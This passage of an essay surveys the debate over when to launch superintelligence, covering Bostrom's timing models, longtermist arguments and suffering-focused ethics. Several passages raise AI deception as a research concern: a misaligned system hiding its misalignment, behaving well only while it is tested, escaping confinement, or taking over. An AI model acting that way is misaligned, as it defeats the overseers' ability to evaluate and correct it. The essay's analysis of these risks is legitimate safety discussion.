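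A better life after the launch is a reason to hurry, but only up to a point. With a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, the risk threshold for launching stays below about 34%, however good the new life is. If the risk started at 50%, even someone who cared only about reaching that life would wait more than three years, because waiting improves the odds of getting there.

Impatience can favor launching superintelligence later or sooner, depending on how much better life would be afterward. If life after the launch would be longer but no better, impatient people should launch later, because most of what they would gain lies centuries away. If it would be ten times better, they should launch sooner. In that case, with a starting risk of 50%, a 3% discount rate shortens the wait from about nine years to about four.

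Bostrom models caution by assuming that each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. In his main version, the value of a life grows with its length to the power of 0.74, a typical figure from studies of how people trade off health and length of life. He remarks that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Someone who valued life this way would also refuse, but would accept if the chance of winning were slightly above 60%. That is still a very high tolerance for risk, and anyone more cautious should wait longer than the last row of the table indicates.

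Economists usually assume that extra income loses its value to people much faster than this. "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), by the economist Chad Jones, studies a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and the planner can tolerate much more risk if the AI also reduces mortality.

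The case for accepting a large risk rests on medicine, particularly on slowing or reversing ageing, rather than on wealth. Extra consumption is worth less to people as they get richer, while longer lives give them more years in which to consume. As a rough calculation with illustrative numbers, suppose that people value a year of life at six times what they consume in it, and that AI would make everyone fifty times richer. If an extra dollar loses half its value whenever income doubles, the gain is worth a one-off extinction risk of up to 39%. If the dollar loses three quarters of its value, the limit is 14%, and if it loses seven eighths, the limit is 8%. If AI also doubled the years people had left, the three limits would be 70%, 57% and 54%.

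### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The calculations so far assume that the risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic because safety researchers now have to study the predecessors of the system that will matter. Once that system exists, they can examine it, test it in confinement and use it to help with their work. He therefore separates the years before anyone can build a superintelligence from a pause between building it and launching it. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three and a half months of the pause and 25% a year for the following year, which together cut the risk roughly in half. The rate then drops to 5 or 10% a year for five years, and finally to 2%.

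If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year during the five years it takes to build the system, it will be 39% when the system is ready. The best pause then lasts 1.3 years and lowers the risk to 20%, after which the harm from waiting longer outweighs the benefit. If the planner can also speed up the building, the best plan is to skip the five years, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 26%. It is therefore worth accepting six extra percentage points of risk to get the benefits five years earlier. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With a starting risk of 80%, however, the planner should take the full five years and then pause for 2.2 years.

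The advice depends on being able to pause before launch. He notes that a leading developer could use its lead over competitors to make its system safer, but that such leads are currently a few months, much less than 1.3 years. A planner who hurried and then couldn't pause because of rivals would launch at a risk of 50%, compared with 39% for one who had taken the five years and also couldn't pause. Rushing to the point where a pause is most valuable makes sense only for someone who can be fairly sure of getting it, and pauses can go wrong in many other ways.

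The model also assumes that a finished superintelligence is harmless until launch, so researchers can study it safely for a year. In reality, it might escape during the tests, or somebody might steal it. The burst of safety progress is another assumption. Researchers can reasonably be expected to learn more from the real system than from its predecessors, but nobody knows whether they would halve the risk in sixteen months.

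With testing, the launch date can depend on what researchers find instead of being fixed in advance. Bostrom supposes that the risk at the start of the pause is one of seven equally likely values, ranging from 1% to 99% and averaging 50%. Researchers run a new test each time they have reduced the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing the test. The planner launches early if the tests go well and keeps working if they go badly.

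The tests help surprisingly little. In the scenario with five years of slow progress, they lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, where the system is available immediately, the average pause gets shorter and the risk rises slightly, from 15% to 17%. The tests are crude, since they can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Better tests would help more if developers were willing to act on the results.

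The best date is also later if something other than superintelligence lowers mortality. In the scenario with a starting risk of 50% and five years to go, the best pause would be 6.3 years instead of 1.3 if ordinary medicine had reduced mortality to 1 in 1,400 a year by the time the system was ready. Bostrom adds that expecting such a breakthrough would be enough to justify a longer wait. If people knew that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, they could reasonably wait fifty years for superintelligence, since most of them would still be alive.

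A commenter under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely this is, although he gives numbers for almost everything else. Bostrom answered that progress on longevity has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He considered this another reason for any pause to come late. The complaint is fair, because anyone who expects the specialised AI of the next twenty years to do a lot for old people has less reason to gamble on superintelligence.

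### The old, the sick and the poor

The best launch date for the average person may suit hardly anyone. Suppose the risk of a launch is 50% today and falls by 10% a year. For someone with a serious illness who can expect to live five more years, the formula gives a threshold of 65%, so launching today is the right choice. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that a successful launch would bring. She would lose almost nothing by waiting for years, and should want a launch only when her own death rate has begun to climb, probably more than twenty years from now, when the risk would be below 6%. People in misery should also generally prefer an earlier date, because they have more to gain and less to lose than people who are comfortable.

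Bostrom builds on this with an argument for speed from prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. If the old, the sick and the poor are worse off and would benefit from an early launch, their interests should count for more, and the launch should come sooner than the average suggests. Poor countries have young populations, who can wait longer. Bostrom argues that this narrows but does not close the gap in remaining years of life between rich and poor countries, which can exceed 25 years at birth.

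It is less obvious that the old are worse off than the young, since they have fewer years left but have already had more. Bostrom compares whole lives. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let either of them live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim just because he has lived for less time. If total lifespan is what counts, concern for the worse off again favours speed, because the unluckiest people in rich countries are those around 80. Today's children will benefit from decades of further medical progress.

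Some people think that about seventy years make a full life and that further years add little. On that view, the young have much more to lose from a failed launch than the old have to gain from a successful one, so the best date is considerably later. Bostrom suspects that the idea appeals mainly because old age is now so often painful and lonely, which a successful launch would change. He also cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. People who value life that much in hospital would presumably value it more with a young body.

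The prioritarian argument has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that the benefits reach the worst off quickly. If new treatments took as long to reach poor countries as the HIV drugs did, poor people would bear the same risk of extinction as everyone else for a smaller and later gain. Second, it judges people by their prospects before superintelligence is launched. A six-year-old killed in a catastrophe would have had one of the shortest lives of anyone now living. Prioritarians who care about how lives turn out should give such deaths enormous weight, and there are about two billion children. For these prioritarians, concern for the worst off is at least partly a reason for caution.

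### Who may take the gamble?

Haggstrom finds it shocking that Bostrom says nothing about consent, since a heart patient consents to surgery and launching superintelligence would put everyone at risk at once. He accepts that requiring permission from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, which he thinks goes too far. But he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone takes what he calls the most momentous action in history. Jan Kulveit raised a related objection in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In his view, the paper leaves the decision to a planner who adds up everyone's years of life and gives no weight to what people want for themselves.

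Bostrom replied to Kulveit that the patient in the surgery example presumably makes the final decision, but that working out the odds beforehand can still help. He argued that one can do the same for AI without first settling who ought to decide. He also thought the real decision would likely come from processes that were neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate.

This is a good reason to do the calculation, but it defends the analogy poorly. A patient who accepts a 20% risk of death risks only his own life, while a company that launched superintelligence at the same risk would impose it on billions of people, many of whom, like the healthy student, would rather wait. But waiting is also imposed on people who never agreed to it, such as the patient with five years to live, who will die because others preferred to be careful. Whether the two impositions are equivalent depends on whether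 killing someone is worse than failing to save them.

In the same discussion, a reader pointed out that the simple model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies like the certain death of 97% of humanity. On life expectancy alone, it would therefore be about as good to kill 97 people in every hundred so that the other three could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that there may be reasons to see a lottery that involves going out and killing people differently from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. He added that the lottery would give some people vastly more life than others, which many would find unfair. But if the difference between killing and letting die matters, it also applies to the launch, because a developer whose machine wiped out humanity would have killed people who could otherwise have expected another 40 years. Anyone who gives weight to that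 difference should want a risk well below the one that maximises life expectancy.

Haggstrom also doubts that people care as much about their own lifespan as the model assumes. He suspects that most ordinary people would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. People want their children to grow up and humanity to carry on, and Kulveit added that they may also want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom does discuss love for others. An old woman may prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may prefer an earlier one for hers, and he expects such wishes roughly to cancel out. That works for relatives who are all alive today, but the wish that there should be people in 2200 is a reason to wait that no opposing wish offsets.

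Even a mild wish of this kind makes the best wait much longer. A reader rebuilt the model and supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait for selfish people is eight months. The less selfish people could wait eleven years and still expect to live about 1,000 more. By then the risk would be about 6% instead of 19%. The waits differ so much because life expectancy changes slowly around the date that is best for selfish people, while the risk of extinction changes fast.

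Maximizing humanity's chance of survival would call for even more caution. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) calculates the best launch date for this goal using almost the same formula, but replaces the individual death rate with the yearly chance of extinction from causes other than AI. If that chance is 0.1% and the risk from AI falls by 10% a year, the threshold for launching is an AI risk of about 1%. Reaching it from 50% would take nearly forty years.

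Binder concludes from the gap between such thresholds that publishing a new safety technique could do harm. A government that fears for its own survival will launch at a higher risk than is good for humanity, and the technique might make the system just safe enough to tempt that government into launching.

Some of the anger at Bostrom's paper is about how others will use it. He writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Haggstrom calls the paper's restriction to existing people a kind of deniability clause, and thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this calculation now and leave the one about future generations for later. The worry is plausible, since Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) reports that Beff Jezos, a prominent advocate of building AI as fast as possible, praised Bostrom for endorsing that position.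 But the paper only partly supports Jezos, because in many of its tables the best choice is to wait several years if the risk is high.

### How fast is the risk falling?

These results all depend on the risk of launching today and on how fast that risk falls, and nobody has measured either. No one has launched a superintelligence, so there is no record from which to calculate a failure rate. Bostrom tries rates of decline from zero to 99% a year, and describes some of these values as perhaps unrealistically extreme.

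The evidence is indirect, and some of it is discouraging. Haggstrom cites a growing body of research, some of it by Anthropic, suggesting that current models are beginning to show situational awareness, meaning some understanding of what they are and what situation they are in. He warns that a misaligned superintelligence with this ability might hide its misalignment or how intelligent it was. This suggests that models may become harder to check as they get better, whereas in Bostrom's model the risk only ever goes down. It doesn't prove that the overall risk is growing, because researchers may be making faster progress elsewhere.

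The value of waiting therefore depends on what developers do in the meantime. If they stopped making their models more capable and spent the time on safety, the risk should fall, though nobody knows how fast. If they kept going at full speed and only launched later, they would have to make a more powerful system safe, and that system might be better at hiding its faults, so a year of waiting might not reduce the risk. AI could also speed up safety research, as it has sped up the rest of AI development, but researchers would then have to trust the work of systems that might be hard to check. Testing has the same problem. Bostrom assumes that a more dangerous system is more likely to fail the tests, but a system that recognised a test might behave well until it was over.

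Uncertainty about how fast the risk will fall is not a reason to launch early. Suppose the risk is 50% today and might fall by either 1% or 50% a year. Waiting four years would lower life expectancy from 700 years to about 660 if the slow rate is correct, but raise it to more than 1,200 if the fast one is. With about 40 years to lose and over 500 to gain, people should wait unless they are almost certain that progress is slow. These figures use Bostrom's inflated death rate. With the real one, waiting four years would be slightly better than launching at once even if progress is slow. If the risk today is only 5%, his death rate makes a four-year wait a mistake at either speed. The real rate makes it a small loss if progress is slow and a small gain if it is fast.

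## Why do many who care about the far future put safety ahead of speed?

The timing models count only people who are alive now, and the answer changes if we count everyone who might live over the next billion years. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) considers how much is lost by delaying advanced technology if a possible future life matters as much as a present one. Bostrom concludes that the loss is enormous but hardly matters compared with even a small risk of extinction. Many longtermists, people who think that our effects on the far future matter most, accept some version of this argument.

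### Ten trillion lives a second

The paper opens with the energy of stars, which could support happy lives but now goes to waste. Bostrom estimates the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If 10 billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10<sup>23</sup> people at a time. If each lived for about a century, 10<sup>23</sup> lives would be lost in every century without settlement. A century has about 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so the loss is over 10<sup>13</sup> lives a second, roughly a hundred times the number of people who have ever lived.

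His other estimate assumes that computers could run human minds. He estimates that one star could power 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second and that simulating a brain needs 10<sup>17</sup>, so each star could support 10<sup>25</sup> minds and the supercluster 10<sup>38</sup>. The loss is then about 10<sup>29</sup> lives a second. The engineering behind this figure is speculative, but Bostrom says it matters only that the numbers are huge, and the lower estimate doesn't assume simulated minds.

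On the total view, this looks like an overwhelming argument for speed, because settling the supercluster one second sooner would add more happy lives than any charity has ever saved.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom then points out that humanity might never settle the stars at all. Suppose that a settled supercluster would last T years and that humanity has a chance P of getting that far. A delay of d years reduces the expected length of that future from PT to P(T − d). If the delay also raises the chance of success by one percentage point, it is worthwhile as long as

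d < 0.01T / (P + 0.01).

Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts one billion years and the chance of surviving to reach it is 99%, raising that chance by one percentage point is worth a delay of up to 10 million years. If the chance is 50%, the limit is almost 20 million. Bostrom doesn't show a calculation, but he states that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of "over 10 million years". Any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades, so he tells utilitarians to make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

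The number of lives lost per second multiplies both the loss from delay and the loss from extinction, so it cancels out of the formula. The delay worth accepting for a given reduction in extinction risk then depends only on how long the future could last. If civilisation could last only another thousand years, a reduction of one percentage point would be worth a delay of about ten years.

Later estimates of the loss from delay are even smaller. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) puts the share of galaxies that move out of reach each year at about one part in five billion. *Astronomical waste*, an encyclopedia entry on the subject, infers from the age of the universe that the yearly loss is about one part in ten billion. At the second rate, a decade's delay loses a billionth of everything attainable. A 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade is an expected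 loss of a thousandth, a million times as much.

Slower is not always safer, because waiting exposes humanity to other dangers, and Bostrom's rule covers the total risk. If the yearly chance of extinction from causes other than AI is 0.1%, as in one of Binder's examples, a year's delay has to reduce the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. If lost starlight were the only harm from delay, a reduction of one part in a billion would be enough. Because other dangers count too, Bostrom could put safety first in this paper and still want an early superintelligence in his other 2003 paper.

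### What the argument assumes

The conclusion depends on adding up welfare across people, so that each person's happiness counts just as much however many others are happy. Someone who cared only about the average quality of life would see no gain in 10<sup>23</sup> extra people as happy as everyone else. Bostrom replies that the conclusion holds as long as a significant part of what matters adds up this way.

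The argument for putting safety first also depends on giving distant welfare roughly the same weight as present welfare. *The discount rate is not zero* shows how quickly discounting reduces the weight of the far future. At 1% a year, the welfare of a million people living 1,500 years from now counts for less than a third of one person's today. At that rate, a billion years of civilisation is worth about as much as one undiscounted century, so reducing risk by one percentage point justifies only about a year's delay. Bostrom writes that the argument can tolerate some discounting, but a constant 1% is clearly too much. Ord rejects this kind of discounting, partly because experiments suggest that people are roughly indifferent to when others receive a benefit, even if they are impatient for their own.

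The future must also be good on balance, which Bostrom considers a weak assumption but many people who put suffering first do not.

Finally, the delay has to reduce the risk. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, doubts that it would. He argues that planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong, and that halting development mostly interrupts this process. This is a good argument about accidents that people survive and can learn from, but it is much weaker for one that kills everyone, although experience with today's systems might still teach developers how to avoid it.

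### The same question for people alive today

Bostrom reached a different conclusion in 2003 for utilitarians with a person-affecting view. Almost any large decision changes which children people conceive, so it changes who will exist instead of making the same future people better or worse off. On this view, therefore, only the six billion people alive at the time counted.

If no existing people would live to see the stars settled, they would each lose an average of 40 years of life to extinction. Bostrom considered this a disaster on the same broad scale as world poverty, hunger and disease. A person-affecting utilitarian would then have no easy way to choose among these problems, and would have to ask which she was best placed to work on.

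But Bostrom thought it overconfident to give less than a 1% chance that a singularity or a cure for ageing would arrive in time for some people alive today. The survivors might live for billions of subjective years with much greater mental powers. A 1% chance of a billion years is worth 10 million years on average, far more than the 40 years that extinction would otherwise take away. This assumes that the billionth year is worth as much as the first. Bostrom noted that Bill Gates did not seem much happier than people with far less money, but he thought that longer lives and better minds might not lose their value in the same way. People alive today would gain these benefits only if they lived until the benefits arrived, so humanity's survival alone would not be enough for them. Bostrom therefore told person-affecting utilitarians to emphasise speed and balance it against the risk of catastrophe,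 while total utilitarians should always choose safety when the two conflict.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) follows up the person-affecting half of this argument. In his introduction to the online version, Bostrom wrote that he had planned to analyse the other half too, but had left it for future work that "might never get done". So his tolerance for risk in the paper doesn't show that he has abandoned the earlier argument.

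### What happens to present suffering

Near-term suffering counts for almost nothing in a total utilitarian's calculation. On Bostrom's lower estimate, about 10<sup>30</sup> people would live in a settled supercluster over a billion years. Reducing existential risk by one part in 10<sup>20</sup> would then add ten billion lives on average, more than the world's present population. Speed outweighs near-term suffering almost as heavily, since settling the supercluster one second sooner would add 10<sup>13</sup> lives. A child's malaria or a pig's life in a crate matters mainly through any effect it has on humanity's chances of surviving.

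One reason critics find this unacceptable is the person-affecting view that the child with malaria has a claim to help, whereas nobody is worse off for never having existed. Defenders often answer that it would be wrong to bury waste that will poison people in a thousand years. That example shows that distance in time doesn't excuse harming people, but it doesn't show that failing to create happy people harms anyone.

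Others object that the argument requires too much of people. Thorstad notes in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that consequentialism, the view that we should do whatever has the best results, already seems to require people to give much of their money to the poor. When effects on the far future are counted, it seems to require them to spend that money on future generations instead, even if that means neglecting poverty and racial injustice. He expects some readers to think this is not even permissible.

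Another problem with the tiny probabilities is that nobody could tell whether a research grant had reduced the risk of extinction by one part in 10<sup>20</sup> or increased it by the same amount, whereas a malaria charity can count the nets it hands out. This objection has less force against efforts that might plausibly reduce a large risk by a percentage point or more. If a pause cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%, people alive today would be a good deal safer too, and the case for the pause wouldn't depend on how many people might someday live in the Virgo Supercluster.

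### If AI takes humanity's place

Barnett accepts that an asteroid could end Earth-originating intelligent life. But he argues that an AI that killed everyone would itself be intelligent and come from Earth, and could go on to settle the galaxies. He considers the deaths of eight billion people a disaster, but thinks that AI would replace humanity and the stars would still be put to use. He compares this to each generation dying and leaving the world to the next, and suspects that people who see an astronomical loss are attached to the human species as such. He argues that an impartial utilitarian has no reason to share that attachment.

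If he is right, the choice is again between risks and benefits to people alive today. Barnett thinks a year's delay would be clearly worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but a decade's delay for one percentage point would not be, because nearly a billion people would die whom faster medical progress might have saved. That figure generously assumes AI medicine would save almost everyone who died during the delay. Bostrom considered the same percentage point worth a delay of ten million years, a million times as long as the one Barnett rejects. The difference comes almost entirely from whether an AI takeover would destroy the value of the far future.

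One reply is that the AI might not be conscious. Bostrom has described a world of technological marvels with nobody there to enjoy them as a "Disneyland without children". Barnett answers that nothing about biology makes it necessary for consciousness, and many of his opponents agree, because they think consciousness depends on what a system computes and not on what it is made of. Anyone who relies on the figure of 10<sup>29</sup> lives a second must at least accept that simulated people would be conscious. But a simulation copies a human brain, and an AI that had learned to run factories and win wars might work quite differently, so one can consistently believe that simulated people would be conscious and doubt that this AI would be.

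The other reply is that the AI's goals might be worthless. Our descendants would probably care about happiness, love and knowledge, while an AI that only wanted paperclips would fill the galaxies with them. Barnett answers that the AIs that take over won't have arbitrary goals, because developers train them on human writing and for human purposes. He says nobody has produced good evidence that these AIs would create less welfare than humans would, and that they might create more. Until there is evidence, he would suspend judgement.

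That answer works only if the two possibilities balance almost perfectly. If an AI civilisation would on average be worth 99% as much as a human one, a takeover would lose only 1% of the future's value, but reducing takeover risk by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of about 100,000 years. If the AI civilisation would on average be better, a total utilitarian should welcome the takeover on balance, which Barnett does not suggest. The question comes down to people alive today only if the averages are nearly identical.

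There is also some reason to expect the AI to do worse, since in this scenario it has just killed eight billion people, which suggests little concern for anyone else's welfare. Humans have a poor record too, as factory farms show, so a human future wouldn't necessarily be ideal. Barnett's objection works against people who treat replacement by AI as exactly like extinction by an asteroid, but it doesn't show that the loss would be small. He also doubts whether anyone can predict the effects of a delay so far ahead, and that doubt would remain even if everyone agreed on the value of AI minds.

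### If the danger never passes

Bostrom places such a high value on reducing existential risk by one percentage point because he assumes that a civilisation that survives the present dangers will last for a very long time. Thorstad considers what happens if the danger continues. Many people who worry about extinction give high estimates of the risk. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and experts at an Oxford conference in 2008 gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by then. Thorstad uses a similar figure of 20% a century.

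In his simplest model, every century of civilisation has the same value v and the same risk r, so the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. That equals four centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20%, and 999 centuries' worth if it is 0.1%.

If someone reduces this century's risk, r, by a fraction f, the chance of survival rises by fr. People who survive the century get its value, v, and the expected value of everything afterwards, which together come to v/r. The gain is therefore fr × v/r, or fv, which doesn't depend on the level of risk. A higher risk leaves more to remove, but it also makes the expected future shorter and so less worth saving. Even eliminating this century's risk entirely would gain only v, the value of one century.

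Cutting a 20% risk by one percentage point is worth a twentieth of a century, or five years. Thorstad concludes that pessimists about extinction have less reason than optimists to think each percentage point is astronomically important.

Adding growth helps less than one might expect. A civilisation that spread through space in all directions at a steady speed would grow roughly with the cube of time. If the risk were 0.2% a century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 75 million centuries at today's value. If the risk were 20%, the same cut would be worth about 60. These growth curves leave out the sudden jump in population that simulated minds might bring. By Bostrom's estimate, one star could support a million billion times as many people as are alive now, so even a short future could contain an astronomical number of lives.

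Pessimists have a more direct argument for safety if the present danger is temporary, an idea Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. He compares someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first person should spend heavily on staying alive. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does, and might as well enjoy the time she has. The table gives the value, in centuries of civilisation, of cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth.

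| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting such a drop unconvincing. The hope that humanity will become wiser lacks detail. In an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, richer societies spend enough on safety to bring the risk down, but the danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas most pessimists blame new technology. Colonies on other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only one in 10,000 a century. A few settlers on Mars would be unlikely to stop a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

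In a footnote, however, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the perils, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single system able to manage the risks. This possibility is the most important one for the choice between speed and safety. If an aligned superintelligence arrived this century and brought the risk down to one in a million per century, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth would be worth about 20,000 centuries. Even if this outcome had only a 1% chance, the cut would be worth about 200 centuries. Nobody knows whether superintelligence would make the world that safe, but many who want to build it early expect it to, so they can't use Thorstad's argument to play down the risk of building it badly.

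The case for safety also doesn't require near certainty that the future will last a billion years. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* uses the example of a 0.001% risk every thousand years, which leaves only a 0.0045% chance of surviving that long. But the average survival time is still 100 million years, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth about a million years of delay.

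Thorstad's objection does not put speed ahead of safety, even if the danger never passes. At a permanent risk of 20% a century, a civilisation that had just survived the arrival of AI could expect about 500 more years. Each year of delay would lose a five-hundredth of that, which is equivalent to adding 0.2 percentage points of risk. If safety research reduced the risk from AI by a tenth each year, waiting would be worthwhile until the risk had fallen to about 2%.

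### When haste brings the end forward

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord asks whether faster progress adds anything to the future at all, a question Bostrom passed over. He draws the future as a curve whose height shows how good things are at each moment, so the area under it is the total value. Bringing all progress forward by a year shifts the whole curve one year to the left. The effect on total value depends on how humanity comes to an end.

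If progress moves ahead by a year and humanity's end comes on a fixed date, say because the sun burns out, humanity loses a year at today's level and gains one at the final level. The net gain is v<sub>τ</sub> − v<sub>0</sub>, where v<sub>0</sub> is the value of a year today and v<sub>τ</sub> is the value of a year at the end. If humanity dies from something it invents, faster progress also brings that invention forward, so nothing replaces the lost year and the change is −v<sub>0</sub>. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), written for the research institute Forethought, Ord compares this second case to skipping an early song on an album that gets better as it goes on, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

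Suppose the final years would be ten times as good as this one. Speeding up progress by a year then gains the value of nine of today's years if the end date is fixed, and loses the value of one if the end also comes a year sooner. It is therefore good on average if there is more than a 10% chance that the date is fixed. In Bostrom's future, where the final years have 10<sup>13</sup> times as many people as today, even a tiny chance would be enough.

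A longer future makes avoiding extinction more valuable without adding to the gain from reaching everything a year earlier. Ord calculates that for a species with a million years ahead of it, a one-year advance is worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in its chance of surviving the near future. He thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve.

For superintelligence, Ord's question is whether it would end humanity or protect it. Hurrying would bring extinction forward in the first case, but in the second it might spare people a year of exposure to engineered pandemics or nuclear war. Ord notes that skipping some risk like this could make faster progress valuable again. That value would come from greater safety, though, and the gain would have to exceed any safety the developers gave up by hurrying.

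Things other than survival can also make the whole future better. In Ord's framework, making every future year 1% better is worth as much as making survival 1% more likely. Improving a civilisation's values before it settles on them could do this, since it might settle on them early and keep them for millions of years. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues on similar grounds that many other projects rival reducing existential risk, even for people who care mainly about the far future. That counts against Bostrom's "priority number one, two, three and four", but it gives little support to speed, since bringing everything forward by a year improves neither values nor the odds of survival.

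Ord's reasoning changes if the present is bad on balance, because skipping a year like this one would then be good. One reader of his essay wanted to skip the present period, believing that the suffering on factory farms outweighs the good in human lives and that progress will eventually end those farms. Ord agreed that this could be right, though it is very different from the usual case for progress. However, if humanity's end date is fixed, skipping a year now adds another at the end, which is an improvement only if the last years are better than this one.

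## Would someone who puts suffering first want superintelligence sooner, later or never?

Bostrom's case for safety treats every happy life that never begins as a loss. Most people who put suffering first see no loss in an empty galaxy, but they are troubled by one where a few billion people live in agony, however happy everyone else is. They still have strong reasons to care about superintelligence, because it could end most of the suffering on Earth or create far more of it elsewhere. Whether they should want it soon depends on how much weight they give to suffering and on what they expect the future to contain.

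### Varieties of suffering-focused ethics

Absolute negative utilitarians hold that only suffering counts, and that pleasure is useful merely because it prevents suffering. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) notes a similar idea of happiness in Epicureanism and Buddhism. Supporters of the view argue that people without pleasure begin to crave it, and that the craving is what hurts. Someone absorbed in music or meditation craves nothing, and her state seems complete even if it isn't intensely pleasant. The main objection is that the view makes joy worthless in itself. If a world contained a billion delighted people and one of them had a headache, an absolute negative utilitarian would have to prefer an empty world.

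Lexical negative utilitarians accept that happiness has value but deny that any amount of it can outweigh suffering. The name refers to dictionary order, in which a word's second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. A milder version applies this only to suffering beyond some threshold, such as torture. Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" shows the view's appeal by describing a joyful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one locked-up child. Many readers side with the people who leave. But pain comes in degrees, which makes a threshold hard to defend. If a minute of pain just above it is worse than a million years just below it, a difference in intensity that hardly anyone could feel matters more than an enormous difference in duration. A second problem is that almost everything people do slightly changes somebody's chance of ending up in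 agony, so anyone who followed the view strictly would decide by those chances and never consider happiness.

On weighted views, happiness can outweigh suffering, but it takes more than one unit of happiness to make up for one unit of suffering. This fits how many people think about their own lives, since few would accept a day of torture in exchange for a day of the greatest pleasure they can imagine. But nobody has found a natural unit for either. Someone who gives the torture 100 times as much weight may think the day of torture contains 100 times as much suffering as the good day contains happiness. In that case she agrees with classical utilitarians, who weight the two equally. The researcher David Althaus suggests asking people how large a perfect society would have to be before they would create it along with 100 people in extreme suffering. Someone who answers 100,000 has a ratio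 of 1,000 for that comparison, though she might give a different answer if the 100 people had depression instead.

Critics also suspect that suffering seems stronger than happiness only because of how humans evolved. A broken leg can suddenly end an animal's chances of having offspring, while no single meal improves them nearly as much, so severe pain was more useful than extreme pleasure. Engineered minds need not share this imbalance, and they might feel pleasure as intense as our worst pain. Someone who puts suffering first can reply that it takes priority because it is more urgent, even if it is no stronger than happiness. A person in agony needs help in a way that a person who is only mildly happy does not.

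Many people who have never heard of negative utilitarianism think it is wrong to conceive a child who will suffer terribly, but see no duty to conceive one who will be happy. They reason that the suffering child is badly off, whereas a child who never exists misses nothing. This asymmetry is hard to turn into a ranking of outcomes. Suppose that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. Then the world is equally good whether Ben is added with a good life, added with a wonderful life, or never exists. But the wonderful life is better for Ben than the good one, so those two worlds can't be equally good. Some philosophers avoid this problem by treating a new life as neutral at best, and as bad if it contains any suffering, which implies that nearly every birth makes the world worse.

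Absolute negative utilitarians and people who accept the asymmetry give no weight to the trillions of happy future lives in Bostrom's argument, and lexical negative utilitarians never let those lives outweigh suffering. Someone who accepts the asymmetry may still care very much about keeping existing people alive. People who merely give suffering extra weight have to compare how much happiness and suffering they expect.

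### How superintelligence could cause suffering

Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor of the Foundational Research Institute in Berlin (now the Center on Long-Term Risk) argue in their paper that some futures would be worse than extinction, just as people consider some conditions worse than death. In one study they cite, a majority of seriously ill hospital patients said that being unable to get out of bed would be worse than death.

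A future can qualify as an s-risk even if most people in it are happy. If 1% of a civilisation of a quadrillion people lived in torment, that would be ten trillion people, about a hundred times as many as have ever lived. Classical utilitarians would dislike this future but might accept it for the sake of the other 99%. They, and almost everyone else, would reject a future in which miserable lives outnumbered happy ones over the whole of history.

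Such a future could come about through what the paper calls suffering subroutines. Pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and it may be the simplest way to do so. A superintelligence that needed billions of worker robots or software agents might therefore build them to feel pain. If it wanted only obedience, it might leave out pleasure, which would be less useful to it than fear. According to one theory in psychology, negative emotions prompt specific reactions such as flight, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and resources over time.

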